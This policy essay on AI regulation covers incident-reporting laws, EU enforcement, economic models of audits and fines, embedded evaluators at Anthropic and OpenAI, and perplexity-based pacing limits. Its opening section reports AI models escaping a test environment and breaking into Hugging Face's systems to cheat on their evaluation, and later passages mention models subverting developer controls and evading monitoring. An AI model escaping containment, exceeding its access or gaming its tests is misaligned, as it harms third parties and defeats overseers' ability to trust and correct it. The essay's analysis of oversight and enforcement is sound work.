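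### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from their test environment. They used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's live systems to cheat on their own evaluation. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, called it the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test and attacking another company's production systems. According to McNeil, Anthropic said on 31 July that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing.

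California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. State officials said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The definition in SB 53 makes this easy to understand. It covers four kinds of event:

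- a theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) that kills or injures someone
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law reserves for incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage
- a loss of control that kills or injures someone
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the developer was running a test designed to provoke this

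Public accounts of the breach describe no injuries or damage on that scale. Most of the listed incidents must be reported only after someone has been hurt. The clause on deception comes closest to covering the breach, but it applies only if the model deceives its developer and there is evidence of increased catastrophic risk. An AI model can therefore break out of a test and into another company's systems without triggering any duty to report.

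GovAI says OpenAI did notify the EU authorities of the breach, though perhaps not before publishing a blog post about it. According to Benifei, the EU learned of the breach from that post. EU rules don't require such incidents to be independently investigated, or developers to routinely share the lessons with one another. The reporting laws have so far added little to what the public knows. According to GovAI, the public has learned of recent incidents only through independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies' own disclosures and the companies that the agents attacked.

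Even under a law with a lower threshold, a developer would have reasons not to report an incident. Suppose that reporting would cost it $50 million in lost customers and extra scrutiny. If it stays silent, there is a 20% chance that the incident comes out anyway, and the developer then loses the same $50 million and pays a $1 million fine. The expected cost of silence is only $10.2 million, so the developer stays silent. The fine would have to be more than $200 million to make reporting cheaper.

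GovAI instead suggests testing "safe harbor" arrangements that make early and honest reporting less costly. In the invented case, a safe harbor that reduced the cost of reporting to $10 million would have the same effect as the $200 million fine. Safe harbors can reduce only the costs that the government controls, such as those from penalties and investigations, and not the cost of losing customers. GovAI would also extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and would require independent investigations of the serious ones. Developers would have to keep specified data, because investigators might otherwise be unable to establish what an agent did.

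### The first requests and the people behind them

Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was talking to both companies about the hacking incidents before its powers began. In late August, it sent its first formal requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mätzler adds that developers of the models the EU considers most risky received additional questions.

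The Commission did not at first name the recipients of its requests. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. In October she disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says that the requests concerned the summer's incidents and that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers those incidents.

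Accounts up to early December describe talks and requests, but no fines. Four months is too short to judge a new regulator, and a request can deter a developer that expects a fine to follow. But developers have not yet seen the Commission complete a case, so they have little evidence that the chance of a fine is near 20%.

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers began, and McNeil reported that the Office was adding 38 staff. Thirty-six evaluators would be about one for each of the 30 or so companies that received requests, or six each if the Office concentrated on six frontier developers. A team of six is more plausible for finding a concealed violation. The Office can also draw on complaints from the public, reports from companies that build on the models, and a confidential channel for whistleblowers. A well-placed employee may find out more than a team of outside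 evaluators. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers, according to Martino Lena.

National regulators in Europe, which will enforce many of the AI Act's other rules, are further behind. 高 reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which body would serve as their contact point, although the deadline was the previous August. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California will need stronger evaluation capacity and better information about serious incidents. New York plans to fund a new oversight office with fees charged to developers, according to Fisher Phillips, so the office's budget should depend less on annual negotiations in the legislature.

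### Paying inspectors to look

Hiring more inspectors won't help if they have no reason to inspect carefully. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies this problem in a "regulatory market", where the government sets safety targets and AI companies must hire licensed private regulators to check whether the companies meet them.

In the model, each private regulator decides whether to invest 1 unit in good tests. In the main example, a regulator that invests has a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, and one that doesn't catches nobody. Companies see this choice before they decide how careful to be. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and "conditional" companies are safe only if their regulator has invested.

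The government can't see which regulators have invested, so paying them all the same fee gives them no reason to do so. Bova and colleagues compare two alternatives. A bounty pays a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back from any that missed unsafe conduct. With a payment of 1.2 units, their formulas give the regulator these profits:

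| Companies | Bounty, regulator invests | Bounty, no investment | Vigilant, regulator invests | Vigilant, no investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Conditional | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, a regulator never profits from investing in tests. A bounty above 1.67 units would make the investment profitable against companies that are always unsafe, but conditional companies would respond to it by becoming safe, so the regulator would have paid for tests and have nobody to catch. The vigilant payment rewards a regulator for deterring conditional companies, because the regulator keeps the money when they are safe.

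The vigilant payment has to exceed the cost of investing divided by 1 − q², where q is the share of unsafe companies a regulator catches without investing. Here the cost is 1 and q is zero, so any payment above 1 is enough. If q were one half, the payment would have to exceed 1.33.

Bova and colleagues then simulate 50 regulators and 50 companies that tend to copy their more successful peers. They focus on cases where companies choose to be unsafe even though they would collectively do better if all were safe. Under bounties, regulators stop investing and companies behave as if there were no regulation. Under vigilant payments, many regulators invest and unsafe conduct falls, but some remains. If companies drift into always being safe, regulators earn 1.2 instead of 0.2 by giving up their tests, and unsafe conduct can then return.

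In this model, a detection rate of about 60% best serves the companies' collective interest. A much higher rate also punishes risks that are worth taking for speed. A government regulator with the same detection rate deters all unsafe conduct where the companies would collectively benefit from safety, but it also slows them down where they wouldn't. Private regulators slow them down less in those cases because they stop investing when good tests no longer deter anybody. When the model includes harm to outsiders and that harm is large enough, which is the more relevant case for catastrophic risks, overregulation stops being an important concern and higher payments become worthwhile.

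The 60% comes from the model's assumptions and doesn't describe any real audit. The vigilant payment also depends on the government discovering what the private regulator missed, which always happens in the model. If the government discovered only a fraction d of the failures, then by Becker's rule a regulator facing conditional companies would invest only if the payment multiplied by d exceeded the cost of investing. With a 20% chance of discovery, the payment would have to be more than 5 units instead of 1.

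Public agencies can face the bounty problem too, because a legislature that judges an agency by the fines it collects may cut its budget when deterrence works and fines fall. Illinois will face a version of the problem when its audits begin in 2028. The model predicts that auditors will spend less on tests if they can keep their fees after missing a violation, unless the state checks some of their work itself.

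## What a regulator can learn about a developer's models

A regulator can act only on evidence. If a developer with a safety effort of 0.2 can produce the same documents and test results as one with 0.8, no rule can fine the careless developer and spare the careful one, however large the fine. Private information therefore makes some outcomes unattainable, either because the regulator can't tell cheating from compliance or because honest developers would rather leave than risk punishment for something they didn't do.

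Developers also decide how to interpret much of the evidence. Martino Lena gives an example from OpenAI's safety report on its GPT-6 Astra model. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests, so when it refuses during a test of its abilities, the testers can't tell whether it would have succeeded. OpenAI cautiously counted refusals as successes, but a developer that counted them as failures would report that the same model was less dangerous. OpenAI also said in the report that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and released the model anyway.

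Martino Lena proposes that the EU's AI Office keep a public list of the points at which developers make such judgements. Each developer would have to explain its choice at each point, so the Office could compare developers. This would help the Office see which questions to ask, but the Office would still have to check the answers.

### What test results can prove

In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Anurag Singh and four colleagues ask when a regulator that sees only a model's outputs can exclude every provider that breaks a standard while keeping every provider that meets it.

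The regulator tests the service on randomly drawn cases. A provider's evidence distribution gives the probability of each possible test result. The provider knows this distribution, but the regulator sees only a sample from it. To enter the market, a provider pays a fee, C, and chooses a licence from a menu. The licence sets the most the provider may earn, between zero and a cap, R, based on the test results. A menu is perfect if every compliant provider can find at least one licence with expected earnings above C and no non-compliant provider can.

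According to their theorem, the regulator can write a perfect menu if and only if the set of evidence distributions that violate the standard is closed and convex. A set is convex if every mixture of two members is also a member. A provider can create a mixture by choosing at random which of two models handles each case. A set is closed if it includes its boundary, so a provider exactly at the limit has to count as failing.

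Suppose a medical AI must be more than 70% accurate in each of two equally large groups of patients. Model A scores 90% in the first group and 60% in the second, and model B does the reverse, so both fail. But a provider that tosses a coin to choose the model for each patient scores 75% in both groups and passes. Because a mix of two non-compliant models can comply, the non-compliant set isn't convex, and so no perfect menu exists.

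The proof relies on averaging expected earnings. Suppose the fee is $10 million and no licence lets a provider of A or B expect to earn more than that. Under any licence, the coin-tossing provider expects to earn the average of what A and B would earn, so at most $10 million. An honest provider whose single model scores 75% in both groups can't expect more either, because its test results have the same distribution as the coin-tossing provider's. So the regulator must either shut out the honest provider or make entry profitable for a provider of A or B.

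The same reasoning applies to any menu. The providers it keeps out can't expect to earn more than C from any licence. Neither can a provider whose distribution is a mixture of theirs, so their distributions form a convex set. The set is also closed, because if a sequence of these distributions converges, the limit earns at most C too. A menu can therefore keep out exactly the non-compliant providers only if their distributions form a closed, convex set.

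To prove the other direction, Singh and colleagues build a menu. Take any compliant provider, Q. If the non-compliant set is closed and convex, a standard result in mathematics, the Hahn-Banach separation theorem, guarantees a flat boundary with Q on one side and every non-compliant distribution on the other. This gives the regulator a way to score test results so that Q's expected score, m, is higher than the best expected score of any non-compliant provider, b. The licence is then:

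earnings = C + a × (score − b)

The best non-compliant provider expects to earn exactly C, while Q expects C + a(m − b), which is more. The regulator chooses a value of a small enough to keep all earnings between zero and R, then repeats the process for every compliant provider.

### Checklists and their repair

Safety rules are often checklists, where a provider that fails any item fails overall. The non-compliant set is then the union of the non-compliant sets for the individual items, and a union of convex sets is usually not convex. A regulator may therefore be able to enforce each item perfectly on its own but not the whole list.

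A standard might require a chatbot to refuse more than 90% of dangerous requests and answer more than 90% of harmless ones. An overcautious model that refuses every dangerous request but answers only 84% of harmless ones would fail. A permissive model with the two scores reversed would also fail. But a chatbot that switches between the two models at random, with equal probability, would score 92% on both requirements and pass.

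Singh and colleagues suggest a conservative fix: also banning all mixtures of non-compliant distributions. In the medical example, that would exclude every provider whose two scores add up to 170 or less, since mixing failing models could produce such scores. An honest provider with equal scores would need more than 85% in each group instead of 70%. Half the range of scores that met the original standard would fail the new one.

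The regulator could instead set a minimum for the average of the two scores, a rule it can enforce perfectly. But a minimum of 70% would let in both A and B, and raising it to 85% would exclude the same honest providers as the repair.

A long audit considerably reduces the problem. The averaging argument applies when earnings depend on one test case or add up case by case. A regulator could instead test 1,000 patients in each group and pay only if both sample scores exceed 70%. An honest 75% provider would almost always pass, and A or B alone almost never would. The regulator would still misjudge some providers close to 70%, and the coin-tossing provider would pass. That provider does give patients in both groups 75% accuracy, so its passing matters only if the regulator wanted a single model that works for everybody.

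Singh and colleagues tested their approach in three experiments. In a simulation, a provider mixed the three prohibited distributions equally. A regulator that compared the evidence with each distribution separately gave the provider a profitable licence, while a regulator that also banned mixtures kept it out.

The next experiment used Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which most waterbirds appear against water, so a model can score well by looking at the background. The entry fee was 15 and the cap on earnings was 250. After enough test pictures, a model trained to do well on hard cases, such as waterbirds on land, reached the cap. An ordinary model that relied on backgrounds never earned back its fee because it did worse on those cases.

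In a simulation, a fairness rule kept out non-compliant providers without a list of prohibited distributions. Some compliant providers near the limit also stayed out, because the test overstated their unfairness.

These experiments used small classifiers and simulated companies. The theory also assumes that providers know their own evidence distributions and enter only if they expect a profit. A developer that would rather deploy at a loss than let a rival win, as in some race models, might pay the fee anyway. The scheme works only if the test results reflect how the model behaves in use. A licence that controls earnings does not prevent harm before a model goes on sale, such as the Hugging Face breach.

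### When the regulator fines the wrong developer

Uncertain evidence can also lead the regulator to fine a developer that followed the rule. Let w be the probability of this happening. Compliance no longer protects the developer completely, so what deters cheating is the difference between the two expected fines:

highest enforceable standard = 0.2 + √((p − w)F/500)

With a $450 million fine and a 40% chance of catching a violation, the regulator in the running example can enforce a standard as high as 0.8 if it never fines a compliant developer. If it fines compliant developers 5% of the time, the effective penalty falls from $180 million to $157.5 million, and the highest standard it can enforce falls to 0.76.

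| Chance of fining a violator | Chance of fining a compliant developer | Highest enforceable standard | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 0.80 | 2.0% |
| 40% | 5% | 0.76 | 2.4% |
| 50% | 20% | 0.72 | 2.8% |
| 40% | 20% | 0.62 | 3.8% |
| 40% | 40% | 0.20 | 8.0% |

A regulator that demands less proof may catch more violators but enforce a lower standard. In the table, the standard falls from 0.76 to 0.72 when detection rises from 40% to 50%, because wrongful fines also rise, from 5% to 20%. If the regulator is equally likely to fine compliant and noncompliant developers, the fine has no effect on safety.

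A fine of $514 million would restore the standard of 0.8 despite the 5% error rate. But a compliant developer would then lose $180 million through extra safety effort and expect another $26 million in wrongful fines. If the market were worth $190 million to the developer, it would leave, although it would have stayed if the regulator were accurate. A regulator with better evidence avoids this trade-off because it catches more violators and wrongly fines fewer compliant developers.

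### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Evidence from inside a company can reveal things that tests of a finished model can't. A regulator that saw which model handled each patient would spot the coin tossing immediately. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model.

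The evaluation group METR tried a broader form of access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models and those models' raw written reasoning.

METR staff then worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs, held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

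On 15 October, Anthropic promised METR's team employee-like access in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's index of model capability had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

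The finding about Anthropic's earlier report is more relevant to enforcement. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

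In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

A regulator would struggle to fine anyone for a statement like the one in August, because 1.97 is less than two. Only someone who had read both versions could see how much doubt the public one left out. But outside review can lead to corrections. METR (2026) reviewed the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report and expected the company to revise the public version.

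The public still can't check most of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated purpose was to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. This concern is reasonable, since publishing a faster training method could intensify the race, but it doesn't apply to sharing the evidence with a regulator, which can keep it confidential.

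In the running example, suppose evaluators inside the developer would find 60% of violations and nobody fines a compliant developer. If all their findings reached the regulator, a $450 million fine could enforce any standard up to 0.93, which is higher than the public wants. If redactions hid half of the violations from the regulator, the same fine could enforce standards only up to 0.72.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives METR. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but Gyges objects that a bank can't send its supervisors away.

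METR later criticised the August report, which is some evidence against the charge that METR is too close to Anthropic to criticise it. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer. METR can publish an unwelcome conclusion, but it can't order Anthropic to change anything, and it needs the company's permission to return.

### Who controls scope and publication

On 16 November, OpenAI announced four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a narrower job than METR has at Anthropic.

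METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI limited the assessment to that run, but METR sets its own priorities within it. The research group Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

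Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI. They will investigate whether training gives models a reason to undermine their developer's controls, whether models do so in tests or internal use, and whether anyone would notice if they did.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
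| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data, records and monitoring systems |
| Scope | Broad enough to cover the company's overall rate of progress | Four agreed questions about models that subvert controls |
| What the company can hold back | It can redact any non-public information, but can't veto publication | It can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
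| What the evaluator can say about redactions | Whether the company made any, and whether important findings depended on them | How they affect its conclusions |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the publication terms for Apollo, and *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (METR and Boero, 2026) gives those for Anthropic. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access.

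Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An engineer might mention, for example, that a monitor was off for a month. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the logs. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits Apollo's conclusions. Readers could treat the refusal as a warning sign, but they wouldn't know whether it concerned something serious or trivial.

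Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims for evaluators to verify or falsify. Evaluators would then know what to test, and a regulator could punish developers for false claims. But a developer can leave out the claims it expects to fail, unless the regulator or the evaluator writes the list of claims.

### The dispute over perplexity

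Limiting the pace of development requires both access and a measure of capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as someone choosing among four equally likely words. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Lower values of either mean better predictions.

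Pachocki would use it, along with other measurements, to set common limits that developers wouldn't cross until they reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

He also published OpenAI's record of 13 models tested on the company's own code, even though it helps competitors. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

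A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, prefers perplexity as a measure because much of the recent acceleration in AI progress seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A limit on computing power alone might miss much of this progress.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but raises three objections to using it as a limit. The main one is that loss measures only the result of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out what the model gains from reinforcement learning. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, reports the figures he gave for OpenAI's models. GPT-4o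 and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Caputo (2025) anticipated this problem in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warning that laws based on the scale of pretraining would miss progress made by other methods. Caputo also cited growing evidence that pretraining might be "hitting a wall". OpenAI's figures are now evidence against that, but the warning about the laws still holds.

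Kaplan also objects that developers could easily cheat by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable but would predict ordinary text badly.

Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of environments in which models practise tasks, and evidence that faulty environments contributed to recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, the limit could slow capability gains but still make each new model more dangerous.

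In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied models that anyone can download and found that, among those with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading developers, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress, even if nobody cheated. In the earlier pacing example, safety knowledge advances at 0.6 of full speed, so a cap that left progress at 52% of full speed would be strict enough, but one that left it at 75%, the top of the interval, would not. Ivanov doubts that the estimate carries over to developers under a cap, who would put more effort into everything the cap didn't cover.

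Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity ignores advances outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies. Larsen and colleagues, of the AI Futures Project, still think a limit on perplexity would be better than nothing, though worse than other ways to slow development. Kaplan would track it alongside a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) likewise argues that AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as model performance.

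Kaplan's broader set of measures would be harder to evade but also harder to enforce. Even with eleven weeks of access, METR produced estimates of Anthropic's acceleration that ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and a limit of 2 would fall in the middle of that range. A regulator that used such estimates to impose fines would often punish the wrong developer. Perplexity can be measured precisely, but outsiders can't reproduce OpenAI's figures without its private code. Evaluators inside each company could run one secret test set on every developer's models, which would make the numbers comparable and reveal any model altered to appear less capable than it is.

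## Rules that bind only part of the supply chain

A regulator that knew everything about a developer's model still wouldn't know how safe the products built on it are. For example, a company that sells software for summarising doctors' notes might rent a general model from a developer and adapt it with medical data. This company is an adapter, a firm that turns a general model into a product. The developer chooses the training, general tests and safeguards, while the adapter handles clinical checks, human review and error monitoring. Benjamin Laufer explains in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that neither can do the other's job well, because the developer can't foresee every clinical use and the adapter can't easily find flaws it inherited. A rule on either firm can change how much safety work the other does.

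### How a weak rule can backfire

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model this as a game with a fixed order of play:

1. The regulator announces a floor (a minimum level of safety) for the developer, the adapter or both.
2. The two firms bargain over how to split the product's revenue.
3. The developer brings the model to some level of safety, d, or drops out.
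4. The adapter raises it to a final level, f, or drops out.
5. The firms share the revenue, which grows with f. If either dropped out, both get nothing.

Let v be the revenue from each unit of final safety and δ the developer's share. Each firm's costs rise with the square of what it adds:

developer's profit = δvf − c₀d²

adapter's profit = (1 − δ)vf − c₁(f − d)²

Suppose the firms split revenue equally, each unit of safety brings in revenue of 2, and both cost coefficients are 0.5. (These units are separate from the 0-to-1 scale of safety effort in the running example.) The developer's profit is then f − 0.5d², and the adapter's is f − 0.5(f − d)².

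Without a rule, the adapter adds 1 unit of safety however much the developer invests, because adding more would cost it more than it would bring in. Each unit the developer invests therefore raises final safety by one unit, and the developer also invests 1. Final safety is 2, and each firm earns 1.5.

Now suppose the law requires the adapter to reach a safety level of 1.8 but requires nothing of the developer. If the developer invests nothing, the adapter has to supply all 1.8 units. The adapter stays in the market because it still earns a profit of 0.18, and it would earn zero if it dropped out. The developer loses 0.2 in revenue but saves 0.5 in costs, so its profit rises to 1.8, and the product is less safe than it would be without the rule.

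| Floor | Developer's investment | Final safety | Developer's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Adapter 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| Developer 1, adapter 1.8 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Developer 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Adapter 4 | 1.17 | 4 | 3.31 | 0 |
| Developer 2, adapter 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

A developer that invests nothing gets a payoff equal to the adapter's floor, so it prefers to invest nothing once that floor is above 1.5. The market would have delivered safety of 2 without the rule, so the rule reduces safety when the adapter's floor is between 1.5 and 2. Adding a floor of 1 on the developer prevents this throughout that range, but a lower one may not. With floors of 0.5 on the developer and 1.8 on the adapter, the developer would invest only the required 0.5, earn 1.675 and leave final safety at 1.8.

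Laufer and colleagues prove that with squared costs, some floor on the adapter alone will backfire whenever both firms get part of the revenue. If the floor is just below the unregulated level, the developer can cut its investment and let the adapter barely comply, which loses the developer almost no revenue and saves it substantial costs. In the example, floors between 1.75 and 2 backfire if the developer keeps a quarter of the revenue, and floors between about 1.26 and 2 backfire if it keeps three quarters.

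A regulator could easily set a legal minimum in this range. If it turned current good practice into law, the minimum would probably be at or slightly below what firms already do.

The paper's example exaggerates the damage to safety because it holds the revenue split fixed. When the firms bargain over the split after learning the floor, safety falls only from 0.5 to 0.49, but the developer's share of revenue rises from 50% to about 88% and the adapter's profit falls to zero.

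Laufer and colleagues then let both firms invest in performance as well as safety, and solved 49,686 versions of the game with different safety floors and revenue splits. Floors backfired under all three bargaining methods, again when set just below the unregulated safety level. In a separate example with one developer and three adapters, a floor on the adapters alone lowered safety in two of the three markets and in total.

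The results also depend on how much safety work raises the cost of performance. If the increase is large, the firms specialise. A safety floor on the developer alone leads it to work on safety while the adapter works on performance, and a floor on the adapter alone reverses the roles. All these results come from solving the model's equations, and Laufer notes that the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law.

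### When both firms gain from a rule

With floors of 2 on the developer and 4 on the adapter, each firm earns 2 instead of 1.5, and the product is twice as safe. Without the floors, they don't reach this outcome because the adapter moves last. Once the developer has invested 2, the adapter does best by stopping at 3, where it earns 2.5 and the developer earns only 1. The developer expects this, so it invests 1. The rule commits the adapter to investing at least 4, and the developer can rely on that.

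Laufer and colleagues show that whenever both firms get a share of the revenue, some pair of floors slightly above the unregulated levels makes both better off. They suggest this may be one reason firms ask for regulation. In the example, floors of 3 and 6 would still leave each firm with the 1.5 it earned without a rule. Floors of 4 and 8 would leave both with nothing, and stricter floors would drive at least one out.

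A floor of 4 on the adapter alone also produces a final safety of 4, because the developer has to invest 1.17 to keep the adapter in business. But the adapter then makes no profit, so any unexpected cost would drive it out of the market.

### Why business customers pay for safer models

The model above assumes that safety brings in revenue. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Nikita Tsoy works out where that revenue comes from. In one example, competing travel agencies use a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. A safer model is therefore worth more to the agency, and the developer can charge more for it even if nobody blames the developer for accidents.

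The developer first invests in safety training, measured by the amount of data it collects. The agencies then bargain over their fees, add safety training of their own and compete for customers. More data means fewer accidents, with diminishing returns. If the developer collects n units of data, they are worth n^ρ units of an agency's own, more specialised data, where ρ is between 0 and 1. Each agency has a target and makes up whatever is missing:

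agency's own data = target − n^ρ, or zero if the developer has already passed the target

The developer pays for all of its data but gets only part of the benefit, because the agencies bargain for the rest. Suppose the developer has half the bargaining power and charges a flat subscription, and ρ is 0.5. The formulas then imply that, as long as the agencies are still adding data, the developer collects a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry, which provides half the safety that the full amount would. The agencies make up the shortfall, so the products are no less safe, but the industry pays more than it needs to.

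An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, so competing agencies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. But with more rivals, each agency has less business to protect and aims for a lower level of safety. The developer benefits from having many customers because one investment serves them all. With ρ at 0.5 and flat fees, doubling the number of agencies doubles the safety the developer supplies, until the agencies stop adding their own. If the developer charges by use instead, it invests less, and less still as the agencies' services become more alike.

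### Audits, fines and subsidies

Tsoy finds that none of the main policies lowers total safety, though some may not raise it.

| Measure | When it raises total safety | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum for the finished product | When it exceeds the agencies' own target | Agencies may give up using AI |
| Audit that holds the developer's model to a minimum | When the developer's work alone takes safety past the market level | The developer may leave the market |
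| Higher fines for accidents | When more safety work would prevent the accidents | Everyone's profits fall |
| Subsidy for the agencies' safety work | When agencies still do some | Needs public money |
| Subsidy for the developer's safety work | When agencies have stopped doing their own | Needs public money |

A modest minimum requirement for the developer may therefore only replace work the agencies would have done. It can still be worthwhile, because the developer does the work once for everybody.

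The two models give different results on backfiring because they make different assumptions about what happens without a law. The agencies fill any gap up to their target even without a law, so a floor below the target gives the developer no new opportunity to save money. The adapter in the earlier example adds 1 unit whatever the developer does, unless the law makes it add more when the developer withdraws.

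The other reason is how the developer gets paid. Under the floor of 1.8, the developer could invest 0.5 at a cost of 0.125 and save the adapter 0.775. But the developer receives a fixed share of revenue, so it gets none of that saving. In Tsoy's model, the developer can recover part of the saving by charging a higher fee.

Real contracts fall between the two. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026) describes developers charging one fee for adapting a model and another for using it. A large customer may be able to negotiate these fees, but a published price doesn't change with one adapter's compliance costs. These rules seem more likely to backfire where developers sell at standard prices to many small adapters.

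Qian and colleagues also find that pushing adapters to compete on price can weaken their reason to improve quality. In their model, policies that promote price competition help consumers only when computing or data preparation is expensive, while stronger competition on quality always helps. They study consumer benefit rather than safety, but the same should be true of safety that buyers can see.

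### How much safety customers demand

Businesses appear to want some kinds of safety. *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), Morning Consult's July survey of 3,003 American business decision-makers, found that buyers' criteria centred on accuracy, security and compliance, and that many buyers were open to changing platforms. VentureBeat's *How Anthropic's safety obsession became enterprise AI's killer feature*, a rather promotional article, quotes the software company GitLab praising Claude's ability to limit "distracting, unsafe, or deceptive behaviors".

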